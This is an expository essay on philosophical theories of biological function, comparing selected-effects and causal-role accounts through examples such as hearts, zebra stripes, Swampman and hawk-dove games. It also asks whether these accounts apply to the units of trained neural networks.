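# Etiological and dispositional accounts of biological function, and whether pluralism about them extends to trained neural networks

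## What it means to say that a part or a system is for something

In biology, the function of a part is what it is for, rather than everything it does. The heart, for example, pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Biologists count the pumping as its function and the sound as a side effect, even though the sound is useful to doctors. Philosophers have argued since about 1960 over what makes pumping the heart's function. On an etiological account, a thing's function depends on its causal history, so hearts are for pumping because of how they came to exist. On a dispositional account, a thing's function depends on what it does or tends to do now. The same disagreement arises over artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, because their inner workings come from training and nobody designs them part by part.

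Biologists themselves often give a shorter answer. When the philosopher Garson (2019), in *The Strangeness of Functions*, asked them what functions are, many replied that a trait's function is just what it does. That cannot be right, because traits do many things that are not their functions: noses hold up glasses. A trait can also have a function that it is unable to perform. A stomach that has shut down after a drug overdose digests nothing, and digesting food is still what it is for. (People also say that poor grades are "a function of" malnutrition, meaning only that one results from the other. That sense of the word, like the mathematician's, is a different one.)

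### Three requirements

Philosophers usually ask three things of an account of function:

- It should show how a claim about function can explain something, typically why the part is there.
- It should separate functions from lucky effects, such as the support that noses give to glasses.
- It should allow for malfunction, in which a thing fails to do what it is supposed to do while keeping the function.

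According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), these have become canonical in the debate, but none is universally accepted.

The case for the explanatory requirement rests on how biologists talk. Garson's main example is the paper "The function of zebra stripes", in which the biologist Tim Caro and colleagues argue that stripes deter biting flies. They treated their five "functional hypotheses" as proposals about what drove the evolution of the stripes, and collected data on where tsetse flies and predators had lived in the past, which would have been strange if they were asking only what stripes do today. In a paper a few years later, the group asked why the giant panda is black and white, which Garson takes to be the same kind of question in other words. The example shows that some function claims, though not necessarily all, are meant to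 explain why a trait exists. Godfrey-Smith (1993) points out in *Functions* that researchers in biochemistry, developmental biology and much of neuroscience often assign functions with no apparent reference to evolution or selection.

Malfunction matters most in medicine. In glomerulonephritis, the kidney's filters swell and the kidney may fail to clean the blood, which doctors treat as a failure to do its job. A camera malfunctions when it cannot do what its manufacturer made it to do, but kidneys have no manufacturer, as Garson observes in *Function and Teleology*, which leaves the question of what gives a kidney its job. Philosophers call the possibility of malfunction the normativity of function. Garson means by this only that a thing can have a function it cannot perform, and makes no further claim about values or duties.

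The best-known dissenter is Robert Cummins, who founded the causal-role account, the view that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system containing it. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, holds that functions help to explain what the whole system can do, not why the part is there. He also does not accept an objective line between functions and other effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* uses the heart as an example: it functions as a pump relative to the body's capacity to circulate blood, and as a noise-maker relative to the body's capacity to make sounds. Cummins rejects the malfunction requirement too, as do the philosophers Paul Davies and Arno Wouters. On this view, a heart too damaged by a hole in its septum to circulate blood does not have the function of circulating it.

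A causal-role account may not have to give up the idea of malfunction. Godfrey-Smith argues that such an account can count a part as malfunctioning when it cannot do what other parts of its type do to support the larger system. This argument works only if the broken part still belongs to the type, and its membership would have to depend on structure or ancestry, because it no longer performs as the others do.

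### How an effect could explain its cause

The explanatory requirement raises a puzzle that philosophers call backwards causation. Causes normally come before their effects, but if zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies, the order seems to be reversed, since a zebra must have stripes before they can deter anything. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr counted this among the reasons why teleological notions, those that refer to ends or purposes, remain controversial in biology, along with the suspicion that using them means assuming a special life-force or attributing minds to things that have none.

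When a person acts to reach a goal, the causes are a desire for the goal and a belief about how to reach it, both of which the person has before acting. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, note that the future success cannot cause the action, because it may never come. The same kind of explanation applies to artifacts. The upright part of a sundial is there because somebody believed that it would cast a useful shadow.

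Cummins then imagines instead that a fragment of stone happened to lodge upright in a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time is now the fragment's function because people use it that way, but this does not explain how the stone got there. For Cummins, the functions of hearts and chlorophyll likewise do not explain their presence, since nobody put them where they are.

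A few philosophers still hold that functions require a designer. Alvin Plantinga argues that since nature is full of functions, there must be a God. Michael Ruse concludes instead that organisms do not strictly have functions, and that biologists who speak of them are using a fruitful metaphor. Most philosophers who write about function look for a position between these two.

Etiological accounts explain why a heart exists by citing what earlier hearts did. A heart's pumping cannot explain how that same heart came to exist, but the pumping of earlier hearts kept their owners alive to have offspring, and the offspring had hearts. The causes therefore all precede the heart whose existence they explain. Dispositional accounts do not need such an explanation, because they deny that a function claim is a causal explanation of why the part exists.

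### From Hempel and Nagel to the 1970s

The modern debate began with Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, who approached functions through a strict theory of explanation. On the deductive-nomological model, which Hempel and Oppenheim set out in 1948, to explain a fact is to deduce it from general laws together with particular conditions. Hempel and Oppenheim already saw the trouble for biology: from the statement that a butterfly's colouring protects it from birds, nobody can deduce that the butterfly has that colouring. In 1959 Hempel worked the problem through for the heartbeat. Circulation counts as its function and heart sounds do not, Hempel proposed, because circulation secures conditions that the organism needs in order to work properly. The explanation of why the heartbeat is there would then run roughly as follows:

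1. This animal is working properly.
2. It works properly only if its tissues receive nutrients and lose their waste.
3. If it had a beating heart, that condition would be met.
4. Therefore it has a beating heart.

The conclusion does not follow, because something other than a heart might meet the condition. Replacing the third line with "the condition would be met only if it had a beating heart" makes the argument valid, but the new line is false, since artificial pumps can keep blood moving. Hempel concluded that a function claim does not give adequate grounds for expecting the part rather than some alternative, and he attributed the impression that it does partly to hindsight.

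Nagel accepted the stronger premise in 1961. On Nagel's analysis, to say that the function of chlorophyll is to enable plants to perform photosynthesis is to say that chlorophyll is necessary for photosynthesis, and as far as anyone knew, this was true in green plants. Cummins objected that the left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, even though a person with a healthy right kidney can do without it. Cummins's deeper objection was that one can deduce the presence of chlorophyll from photosynthesis without explaining why plants have it, just as one can deduce a building's height from its shadow without explaining why the building is that tall.

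In the 1970s, Larry Wright dropped the demand for deduction but kept the idea that a function explains why a thing is there, while Cummins gave up that idea. Most later accounts follow one or the other. Wright's definition took two lines, and Godfrey-Smith contrasts it with the definitions of the 1960s, which were "at least six lines long and four variables deep".

### Functions and goals

A heart has a function but is not itself goal-directed. Goal-directedness belongs to whole systems, which have it when they tend to reach or keep some end state despite disturbances, as a mammal keeps its body temperature steady through a cold night. Theories differ over what this tendency consists in. Some define a part's function by its contribution to the system's goal, but function and goal-directedness are distinct notions, and Nagel gave them separate lectures in 1977. Suppes (2012) reports in *Reflections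 on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that one of Nagel's examples was the knee-jerk reflex, which runs under the control of a built-in program but lacks the persistence that a goal-directed process needs. The reflex may well have a function even though it is not goal-directed.

In biology, functions belong to the features of organisms and groups, not to the organism or group as a whole. A zebra keeps its temperature steady and finds its way to water, but Garson remarks that nobody would have known what the title meant if Caro had called the paper "The function of zebras".

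An artifact, by contrast, can be for something as a whole. A camera is for taking pictures because people make and use cameras for that. Some things have both kinds of function, such as the marijuana-sniffing hound that Garson mentions. The dog's nose has a biological function because of the dog's ancestry. The dog as a whole has a job because its handlers gave it one, and it also has its own goals, which may or may not fit the job. Garson thinks that biological and artifact functions need separate theories, but admits that this follows from Garson's preferred theory of function and has no independent support.

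### Trained networks

An artificial neural network is hard to place in this scheme. It is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. Engineers choose how to arrange the units but not the weights, which typically start out random and are then adjusted by training.

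Training needs a measure of error, the loss. A language model, which is a network that works with text, gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Its loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to the one that did come next. If that probability was 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and if it was 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight *w*, the computer calculates how fast the loss *L* would change if that weight alone increased slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

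new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this update many times on fresh batches of data. Nothing in the formula specifies a task for any unit. Each weight changes according to its effect on the loss, and any division of labour among the units results from these changes.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The network produces answers or takes actions, a grader scores them, and weight updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a person, a second network trained on people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The network's training history is the whole sequence of data, feedback and weight updates.

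After training, a neural network's weights usually stay fixed during ordinary use, though developers may train it further and release a new version. A chatbot can use someone's name ten messages into a conversation without any change to its weights, because the name is in the text it is processing.

People may use a trained network for tasks that played no part in shaping it. For example, a group of units might first form because it helps to predict text. Reinforcement learning might then strengthen it because it raises the scores of certain answers, and a hospital might later use the network to draft letters to patients. One could say that the units are for predicting text, for earning reward, or for whatever they contribute to the letters. One could also say that they merely have effects, as the heart makes sounds without being for making them, and that only the hospital has a purpose.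 The question of what the units are for also arises for the network as a whole.

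## The view that functions come from selection history

### From Wright's definition to natural selection

On Larry Wright's definition of 1973, the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Under Wright's definition, pumping blood is a function of hearts since hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping is a consequence of their being there. Thumping is also a consequence, but hearts are not there because they thump, so thumping is not a function. Wright wanted one definition for both organs and artifacts, and he did not limit the kind of history that "because" could refer to.

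Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that Wright's conditions are too permissive. He imagined a scientist who connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. The hose breaks, and the gas knocks the scientist out before he can fix it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the break. Both of Wright's conditions hold, but releasing gas is not the break's function. In another of Boorse's cases, a man stays obese because his obesity keeps him from exercising, but preventing exercise is not the function of obesity.

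Karen Neander, in a 1983 thesis and papers from 1991, and Ruth Millikan, in a 1984 book, kept Wright's idea but specified natural selection as the history that counts. In Neander's later summary, an item's function is "what it was selected to do". This selected-effects account is the main etiological account today. It excludes Boorse's cases because the break in the hose does not descend from earlier breaks that multiplied by releasing gas, and the man's obesity has no such ancestry either.

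Millikan's definition of function is broader than Neander's. Neander defines the function of an organism's part as what earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors and caused selection of the genes behind the part. Millikan requires only that an item be a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did the same thing, and that it exist partly because they did it. Copying can happen without genes, so her definition can also cover learned behaviour and words. Neither definition covers everything that Wright's did. A newly invented sundial has no ancestors, so its function needs another explanation, such as the inventor's intentions.

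### The definition applied to the heart

Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, separates the requirements that different wordings of the account run together. On the stricter version, which Buller calls the strong theory, a trait T has the function of producing an effect E when:

1. Offspring inherit T from their parents.
2. T contributed to the survival or reproduction of the organism's ancestors by producing E.
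3. At some time, T had variants among organisms that faced the same environmental demands.
4. Organisms with T did better than organisms with the variants, at least partly because T produced E.

Animals inherit hearts, so the heart meets condition 1. It meets condition 2 because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which carried oxygen and nutrients to the tissues and kept the animals alive long enough to breed. Conditions 3 and 4 require rivals. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, imagines one population with fully developed hearts and another with less efficient "proto-hearts". If the animals with fully developed hearts left more descendants because their hearts pumped better, then pumping blood is a function of the heart. Heart sounds fail conditions 2 and 4 because they did not help the ancestors survive or breed.

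Condition 3 requires a shared environment to rule out false comparisons. If one person lifts a chair and another cannot lift an identical chair because it is bolted to the floor, the difference is not due to their strength. Similarly, if some animals outbreed others only because they live in an easier place, their traits do not explain their success.

Buller prefers a weak theory that keeps only conditions 1 and 2. The weak and strong theories disagree about traits that never had a rival. For example, a chemical step in the making of sperm might never have varied, because the necessary mutation never occurred. The animals could not breed without this step, but selection cannot have favoured it over alternatives that did not exist, so it has no function under the strong theory. Such traits may be common. Field studies have found selection on many features of body form, on few physiological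 traits and on almost no biochemical ones, and Buller thinks the most likely reason is that physiology and biochemistry vary much less. This is a good argument against requiring a trait to have had rivals in order to have any function. But most defenders of the account have kept the requirement, because they want a trait's function to explain why that trait exists rather than another.

The conditions concern the success of organisms because a definition based on selection alone can count harmful effects as functions. In fruit flies, for example, the segregation distorter gene sabotages sperm that carry the other version of the chromosome. In a male with one copy, it ends up in 95 to 99% of the working sperm instead of the usual half. Males with two copies are sterile or die young. The gene survives because it disrupts sperm formation, so a definition that mentioned only selection would make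 this disruption its function. Biologists do not describe the gene that way. Godfrey-Smith therefore added that a functional trait must help the larger system that contains it, and Buller finds the same requirement in Millikan's and Neander's fuller definitions. The requirement fits biological usage, but it does not follow from the idea of selection alone.

Malfunction needs no further machinery. A heart's history settles what its function is, and its present condition settles whether it can perform that function. A heart in cardiac arrest still descends from hearts that spread by pumping, so it still has the function of pumping. Garson compares having a function with being an igneous rock or somebody's sibling, which also depends on the past and not on present abilities. The heart also remains a heart, because for Millikan its membership of the type comes from descent and not from performance.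 (Paul Davies argues that the account cannot deliver malfunction even so.)

A trait can also fail to perform its function without malfunctioning. Millikan defines Normal conditions as those in which a trait's ancestors performed the function. A swimmer's lungs stop working when they fill with water, but nothing is wrong with them, because no ancestor's lungs ever worked in those conditions. A trait can have a function that it rarely performs. Fertilising an egg is the function of sperm, even though most never do it, because sperm exist today as a result of the ones that did.

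### Selection of and selection for

Everything an animal inherits has come through selection in some sense, including the redness of its heart. To separate functions from such by-products, philosophers use a distinction that Elliott Sober illustrated in 1984 with a child's toy. The toy is a closed tube containing balls of several sizes, with shelves whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the lowest level. There is selection *of* green balls, because they end up at the bottom, but selection *for* small size, because the balls got there by being small and would have fallen just as far if they were red.

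Buller applies the distinction to polar bears, whose warm coats are also heavy. Bears with warm coats and bears with heavy coats had the same average reproductive success because they were the same bears. Counting offspring therefore cannot show whether the coat is for warmth or for weight. A biologist has to find out how the coat helped, which was by keeping bears warm enough to survive; its weight did not help. This is the kind of analysis Cummins proposed, which identifies what a part contributes to a capacity of the whole. Buller concludes that even the strong theory depends on causal-role analysis and applies it to ancestors.

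The distinction also answers one of the objections that García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) raise in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*. They argue that if passing a trait on were enough to give it a function, then the red colour of heart muscle and silent mutations, which change the DNA without changing the protein it codes for, would have functions. They direct this objection only at versions of the account that leave out "selection for". In the other versions, redness has no function because it did not cause any organism's success.

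It is less clear whether the distinction can settle a well-known puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in its natural surroundings are mostly flies. A state in its visual system triggers the snap. Some philosophers hold that what such a state is about depends on its function, a position called teleosemantics. Jerry Fodor objected that selection history does not determine whether the state is about flies or about small dark things, because ancestral frogs that caught one also caught the other and were equally successful under either description.

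Sober's test works when one property caused the selection and the other was only correlated with it, as colour was in the toy. In the frog's case, both properties contributed. The object triggered the visual system because it was small and dark, and it was nourishing because it was a fly. Neander concludes that the state is about small, dark, moving things, because responding to them is the visual system's own contribution. Millikan concludes that it is about frog food, because the mechanisms that use the state succeed only when food is there. If the frog responds to a lead pellet flicked past it, it has made a mistake on Millikan's view, but on Neander's it has correctly detected something small and dark.

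This is a fairly mild problem for accounts of function, because the frog's visual system can have the function of detecting small dark things and, by doing so, of helping to feed the frog. It is a harder problem for teleosemantics, which needs a single answer about what the state represents. Rama adds that philosophers assign functions to the frog's visual system without first checking how it evolved, even though, by their own theory, the function depends on that history.

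### Feathers and recent selection

The use of a trait often changes. García-Valdecasas and Deacon cite fossil evidence that feathers first served to insulate dinosaurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a different sequence, in which feathers spread because they attracted mates, later helped to keep animals warm, and only then proved useful as surfaces for flight. In both accounts, feathers had other uses before flight. In 1982 Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for traits that take on a use for which selection did not originally favour them, including traits that selection had never favoured at all.

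Exaptation is a difficult case for a definition of function that requires only selection "at some time". Ostriches use their wings for balance and display, but they descend from birds that flew, and selection once favoured their wings for flight. If that past selection were enough, the wings would still be for flying, and every ostrich's wings would be malfunctioning.

Godfrey-Smith's answer, his 1994 "modern history" theory, is that only recent selection counts. A trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has recently kept it in the population. Ostrich wings have lost the function of flight and gained those of balance and display, while a gull's flight feathers are for flying, regardless of what feathers did for dinosaurs. Paul Griffiths proposed that the relevant period is one long enough that the trait would probably have started to degenerate if it had contributed nothing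 to fitness.

There is still no exact moment at which a trait gains or loses a function. When feathers first helped an animal glide, this was a lucky benefit, and it became a function as selection began to preserve feathers for that reason. Ron Amundson and George Lauder objected that this vagueness makes claims about function impossible to test. The objection seems too strong, since the shift from one use to another is gradual and biologists can often tell its beginning from its end. A more serious difficulty is that a trait with no recent variants has undergone no recent selection, so a useful trait would lose its function merely because every animal had it. Defenders can reply that harmful mutations keep appearing and selection keeps removing them, so a complete lack of variation should be rare. Where it does occur, they would need something like Buller's weak theory.

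### Selection without reproduction

Selection also takes place within a single lifetime. A caged rat may run, jump or pull a lever. If pulling the lever brings a food pellet, the rat comes to pull it more often than it runs or jumps. It pulls the lever now because earlier pulls brought food, and this explanation has the same form as the explanation of zebra stripes. Millikan and others therefore held that learning by trial and error creates functions, and Millikan described each repetition of a behaviour as a copy of the one before.

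Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, doubts that functions require copying. The rat's brain may be more accurately described as retaining one disposition and losing others. Similarly, a developing brain makes more synapses, the connections between nerve cells, than it will keep, and those that fire in step with their neighbours tend to survive. Synapses don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. On Garson's generalized theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that made it reproduce more than its rivals in a population or outlast them. He calls the second process "differential retention".

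People accept the older theory because it explains why a trait is there, separates functions from lucky effects and allows for malfunction. The argument for this extension is that a history of retention does all of this too, so requiring reproduction is arbitrary. That conclusion fails if the wider theory gives functions to things that plainly lack them, and critics have looked for such things.

Critics often use rocks as a counterexample. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but resisting erosion is not the function of their hardness, and a rock that wears away has not malfunctioned. Garson first replied that rocks on a beach are not a population, because one rock's erosion has no effect on another's. Neander then suggested rocks that do affect each other, in a pile that grinds together in the surf. Peter Schulte described a rockfall, and Brandon Conley described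 a rock-tumbling machine in which every rock can strike many others.

In a later restatement, Garson accepts that these examples defeat the original definition and revises it. Members of a population must now be of the same type and affect one another's prospects by using a common resource. Two mice racing for one food pellet meet this condition, as do animals that help each other reach a pool of water. Rocks that grind together fail it because they use nothing that other rocks need. The revision also excludes Boorse's broken hose, because the break did not outlast any rival breaks. A theory based on persistence might otherwise have let that example back in. An animal's behaviours would qualify if its limited time counts as the resource, since a rat cannot run and pull a lever at once. Whether training a neural network counts as selection is a separate question.

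Garson points out that requiring reproduction would not exclude every odd case. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into certain gaps. By an accident of the machine's design, smooth bearings fall in more easily than rough ones. Smooth bearings therefore multiply because they are smooth, but their smoothness has no function. Garson's revision may not exclude this case either, because if there are few gaps, the bearings compete for them, and a gap looks like a common resource.

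The generalized theory also allows one trait to have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system evolved to make animals seek food and sex, but in a person with an addiction, learning may have given it the function of making that person seek cocaine. Harriet Fagerberg counts this against the theory. Garson accepts the conflict but replies that the traditional theory has conflicts too, because selection among groups can oppose selection among individuals. This reply defends the generalized theory against the traditional one, but it doesn't give doctors a rule for deciding which function matters when they call something a disorder.

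### New traits, accidental duplicates and Harvey

On the selected-effects account, a trait with no history of selection has no function. If a mutation gave one animal a useful new organ, the organ would have no function until selection had acted on the animal's descendants. García-Valdecasas and Deacon find this counterintuitive, because the organ already helps the animal. Defenders reply that a trait can help an animal without having a function. The new organ's benefit explains why later animals have it, but nothing the organ does can explain how the first one arose.

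On Millikan's account, a new thing can get a function from the older mechanism that made it. An antibody against a new virus may be unlike any before it, but it has what she calls a derived function, because the mechanism that made it has the function of making antibodies to fit whatever invades the body. Conley would treat synapses the same way, without using Garson's extension.

Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, describes a related case that requires a small change to the definition. Some water fleas grow small teeth on the neck when they sense chemicals from a predator. A flea may grow these teeth even if its direct ancestors never encountered the chemicals and so never grew them. The teeth still clearly have the function of protecting the flea. Okasha proposes that the relevant history should be that of the individual's population, not only that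 of its direct ancestors.

No such repair answers the Swampman objection, which comes from a 1987 thought experiment by Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, rearranges its molecules into an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate walks, talks and has something in its chest that pumps blood. Since the duplicate has no ancestors, the selected-effects account implies that the thing in its chest is not for pumping blood, which many people find absurd.

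Millikan accepts the result. She treats the account as a theoretical definition, like the statement that water is H2O. Such a definition states what functions are in the actual world, and it need not match what people would say about an imaginary case. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical make-up would not be water. Defenders can add that biologists already classify by descent, so the duplicate would not belong to the human species either.

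This reply is consistent, but it does not remove all of the discomfort. If the duplicate collapsed, a cardiologist would find that its heart was failing and treat it in the usual way, without asking where the duplicate came from. This suggests that at least some of what doctors mean by a failing heart concerns the body as it is now. A defender of selected effects can say that the cardiologist is relying on the heart's resemblance to ordinary hearts, which do have the right selection history.

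William Harvey presents a similar problem in a real case. He correctly held in the seventeenth century, two hundred years before Darwin, that the heart's function is to pump blood. If "function" means "effect that selection favoured", Harvey seems not to have understood his own claim. Millikan again replies that the account does not describe what people have in mind when they use the word. People could recognise water long before anyone knew its composition, and Harvey could identify the heart's function without knowing what makes it a function. Neander instead treats the account as an analysis of a concept, but only of the concept that modern biologists use. Millikan's answer fits Harvey better, since it allows him to have been right about the same thing that biologists discuss today.

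### The claim that functions are causes

García-Valdecasas and Deacon raise another objection, which applies to every version of the account, including Garson's. They compare natural selection to a sieve, which lets some traits through and blocks others but does no physical work. Organisms do the work of staying alive and reproducing, and they must also produce more offspring, antibodies or synapses than will survive, or selection would have nothing to act on. Hearts, for example, had to pump before selection could favour them. They conclude that the function was already there as a cause of selection, and that the selected-effects account wrongly treats it as a result.

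Critics also argue that the selection-history account leads to an infinite regress. On this account, a heart today has its function because of what earlier hearts did. If what those hearts did was functional only because of still earlier selection, the explanation never reaches a starting point.

A defender can grant that selection causes nothing itself, because the definition does not require it to. In conditions 1 to 4, the ancestors' hearts do the pumping, and selection is the resulting difference in how many descendants the ancestors leave. The regress would follow only if the ancestors' pumping already had to be a function, but the conditions require only that it helped. The first simple tube that moved blood could help its owner without having any function, and the tubes of later generations could have the function of moving blood because the first one helped.

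The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "function". Both sides agree that useful pumping came before selection, and García-Valdecasas and Deacon want to call that pumping a function. But they also think a function should help explain how an organism keeps itself alive now, and they propose to measure it by the work the organism does at each moment against decay. On the selected-effects account, pumping affects how the heart works today, but the fact that pumping is the heart's function does not. This will not satisfy anyone who expects a function to be a present cause, though it is less of a problem for those who want to know why hearts exist.

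Rama also replaces "no function without selection" with "no selection without function". The criticism applies to the selected-effects account only when its defenders treat selection as an outside force that alone shapes organisms to fit their surroundings. Rama objects that selection cannot by itself explain why a trait persists, because every zebra embryo has to build its stripes anew, and organisms actively regulate how they develop. Some traits also exist for structural reasons. Gould and Richard Lewontin compared them to spandrels, the spaces that necessarily appear where arches meet a column. If stripes had done nothing for zebras and had resulted only from the way patterns form in skin, they would be neither products of selection nor mere accidents, and Rama argues that Garson's contrast between functions and lucky accidents does not cover such traits.

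Neither argument seems to refute the account. Garson describes selection as one part of the explanation of a trait, so adding development does not contradict it. The distinction between functions and accidents applies to a trait's effects, not its existence. Structural causes could explain why such stripes exist, but if the stripes then happened to repel flies, that benefit would still be an accident. Rama proposes instead that development produces a trait with a function, which then causes selection. Rama acknowledges that nobody has fully worked this out yet. The proposal would have to explain what makes an effect a function before any selection has happened.

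### When fitness depends on what is common

In the most detailed recent challenge, *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* (2022), Christie, Brusse and colleagues accept that selection shapes traits but argue that functions explain traits only when the environment stays the same while a trait spreads. If flies avoid stripes and always will, "stripes deter flies" is a fair summary of why zebras have them. But suppose flies evolve to land on whatever pattern is most common. Stripes then deter flies only because they are rare, and would attract flies if most animals had them. The selected effect definition gives stripes the same function in both cases, although the evolutionary explanations are quite different.

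Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a trait's success depends on how common it is. In the standard model, the hawk-dove game, two animals meet over a resource. Hawks fight for it and doves give way. Suppose the resource adds 2 units of reproductive success and losing a fight subtracts 4. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Two doves share the resource and get 1 each.

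The average payoffs are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk receives | −1 | 2 |
| Dove receives | 0 | 1 |

If a share *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk receives on average −1 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p*, and a dove receives 1 − *p*. When one animal in ten is a hawk, hawks average 1.7 and doves 0.9, so hawks spread. When nine in ten are hawks, hawks average −0.7 and doves 0.1, so hawks decline. When half are hawks, both average 0.5 and the proportions do not change. In general, the population is in balance when the share of hawks equals the value divided by the cost, here 2/4.

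Gouldian finches in northern Australia behave somewhat like this. Red-headed birds are aggressive and drive black-headed ones from nesting holes, while black-headed birds put more effort into raising their young. Black-headed birds outnumber red-headed ones by about three to one. On the selected-effects account, the function of the red-heads' raised testosterone is to defeat rivals for nest holes. Christie and colleagues object that this does not explain why a quarter of the birds have the trait, or why both types survive. They add that if red-heads had settled an area before black-heads arrived, red-heads would have declined until they reached the balance point. Red-heads would then never have done better than black-heads, so on the selected-effects account their aggression would have no function.

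Okasha agrees that the function is not the whole explanation, but argues that this is true of any function. Even for the gills of fish, a full explanation would include the ancestral population, the genes and the available alternatives, with the function as one indispensable part. Okasha thinks it is enough that a complete evolutionary history would settle what the function is, even if different histories can lead to the same function. As for the birds that arrived first, selection now keeps their aggression in the population, because red-heads that stopped winning nest holes would soon disappear.

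Garson likewise holds that a function helps explain why a trait is present in a population at all, not why it is as common as it is. In the ruff, a wading bird, about 1% of males look like females, and their unusual features still have functions. Kingsbury argues that any degree of selection is enough to give a trait a function. Shea argues that functions can still pick out the outcomes that selection has stabilised, which is all a theory of mental content needs from them.

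These replies save the account by weakening its main appeal. Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, asks what then justifies singling out the selected effect from the other factors the explanation needs. A possible answer is that only the selected effect is something the trait itself does to help its bearers. The proportion of doves in the population matters just as much to the hawks' success, but it is not something hawkishness does.

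Okasha thinks a different kind of case causes more trouble. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males defend large territories, blue-throated males defend smaller ones, and yellow-throated males look like females and sneak matings. Yellow beats orange, orange beats blue and blue beats yellow, so each type keeps rising and falling in turn. At any time, most males are using a strategy that is not the best available. Okasha's intuition is that none of the strategies has a function, but the selected-effects account gives one to each, since each has at some time spread because of its effects. Requiring a trait to be useful now would make its function appear and disappear over the cycle. A defender could answer that holding large territories helps explain why there are still orange males, because they would have died out long ago if it had not brought them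 back each time they became rare. Nobody knows how often natural populations behave this way.

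## The view that a function is a part's present role in a system

The causal-role account avoids these questions about past selection because it leaves history out of the definition of function. Cummins proposed it mainly with psychology in mind, about ten years after some anatomists had begun using a similar notion.

### How a function explains a capacity

Cummins distinguishes two ways of explaining what a thing can do. One is to apply a general law. A cork released under water rises because it is less dense than water, and Archimedes' principle, which holds for every object, gives the upward force. The other is to break the capacity down into simpler ones that combine in an organised way. An assembly line can make its product because each worker or machine completes one task and the tasks follow a set order. A worker can do many other things, but their function on the line is the task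 that helps to explain how the line makes the product. Cummins holds that functions belong only to explanations of this second kind.

His definition relates a part to a system that contains it and to a capacity of that system. The function of part X in system S is to do F, relative to an explanation of S's capacity to do G, when:

1. X is able to do F in S.
2. The explanation correctly accounts for S's capacity to do G, partly by citing X's ability to do F.

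Let X be the heart, S the circulatory system and G the delivery of oxygen to the tissues. Blood picks up oxygen in the lungs, the heart pumps the blood through the arteries, and the tissues take up the oxygen. Pumping is the heart's function in the circulatory system because the heart can pump and its pumping is part of this explanation. The heart can then be analyzed as a system itself, taking the place of S. It can pump blood forward because its muscular walls squeeze the blood and its valves stop the blood from flowing back.

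| System | Capacity to explain | Part | Function of the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory system | Delivering oxygen | Heart | Pumping blood |
| Circulatory system | Delivering oxygen | Arteries | Carrying blood to the tissues |
| Heart | Pumping blood | Muscular walls | Squeezing the blood |
| Heart | Pumping blood | Valves | Keeping the blood moving one way |

Biologists can then analyse the muscle and its cells, until the remaining capacities are simple enough for physics and chemistry to explain. A whole organism, in turn, has a function only if it belongs to a larger system, as a bee belongs to a hive.

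None of these steps explains why animals have hearts, and Cummins denies that natural selection explains it either. His example is the contractile vacuole, a small sac with which single-celled organisms in fresh water expel the excess water that seeps into them. Some marine species have the sac too, although they tend to lose water rather than take it in. Cummins concludes that what the sac does has no effect on the processes that put it there. An organism has the sac because its genes specify it, and mutation produced those genes regardless of their usefulness. Selection can remove some genetic plans from the population, but it cannot change the plans themselves.

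This argument proves less than Cummins wants. He allows that selection may explain why organisms with the sac exist, which is usually what defenders of selected effects want to explain. Neander also gives selection a creative role, since new mutations alter the plans that earlier selection has kept, and past selection therefore affects which plans can arise next. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* accepts Cummins's main point, that functional analysis explains a system's present capacities, but rejects his further claim that a structure's function can play no part in how the structure came to exist. The two conditions above do not depend on that further claim.

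### Mechanisms and their levels

Cummins did not specify what counts as a system or as organisation. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, proposes that the system should be a mechanism, meaning a set of things whose activities are organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end condition.

Craver contrasts the circulatory system with a glass of gin. The gin's volume is the sum of the volumes of its portions, and stirring the gin or swapping one portion for another doesn't change it. A heart and a kidney, however, are not interchangeable. The heart has to be the right size for the large vessels on either side of it, and blood has to pass through the lungs before the heart sends it to the rest of the body. Specifying the heart's role means describing its place in this arrangement. Researchers often discover such roles by removing, moving or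 altering parts and observing what goes wrong.

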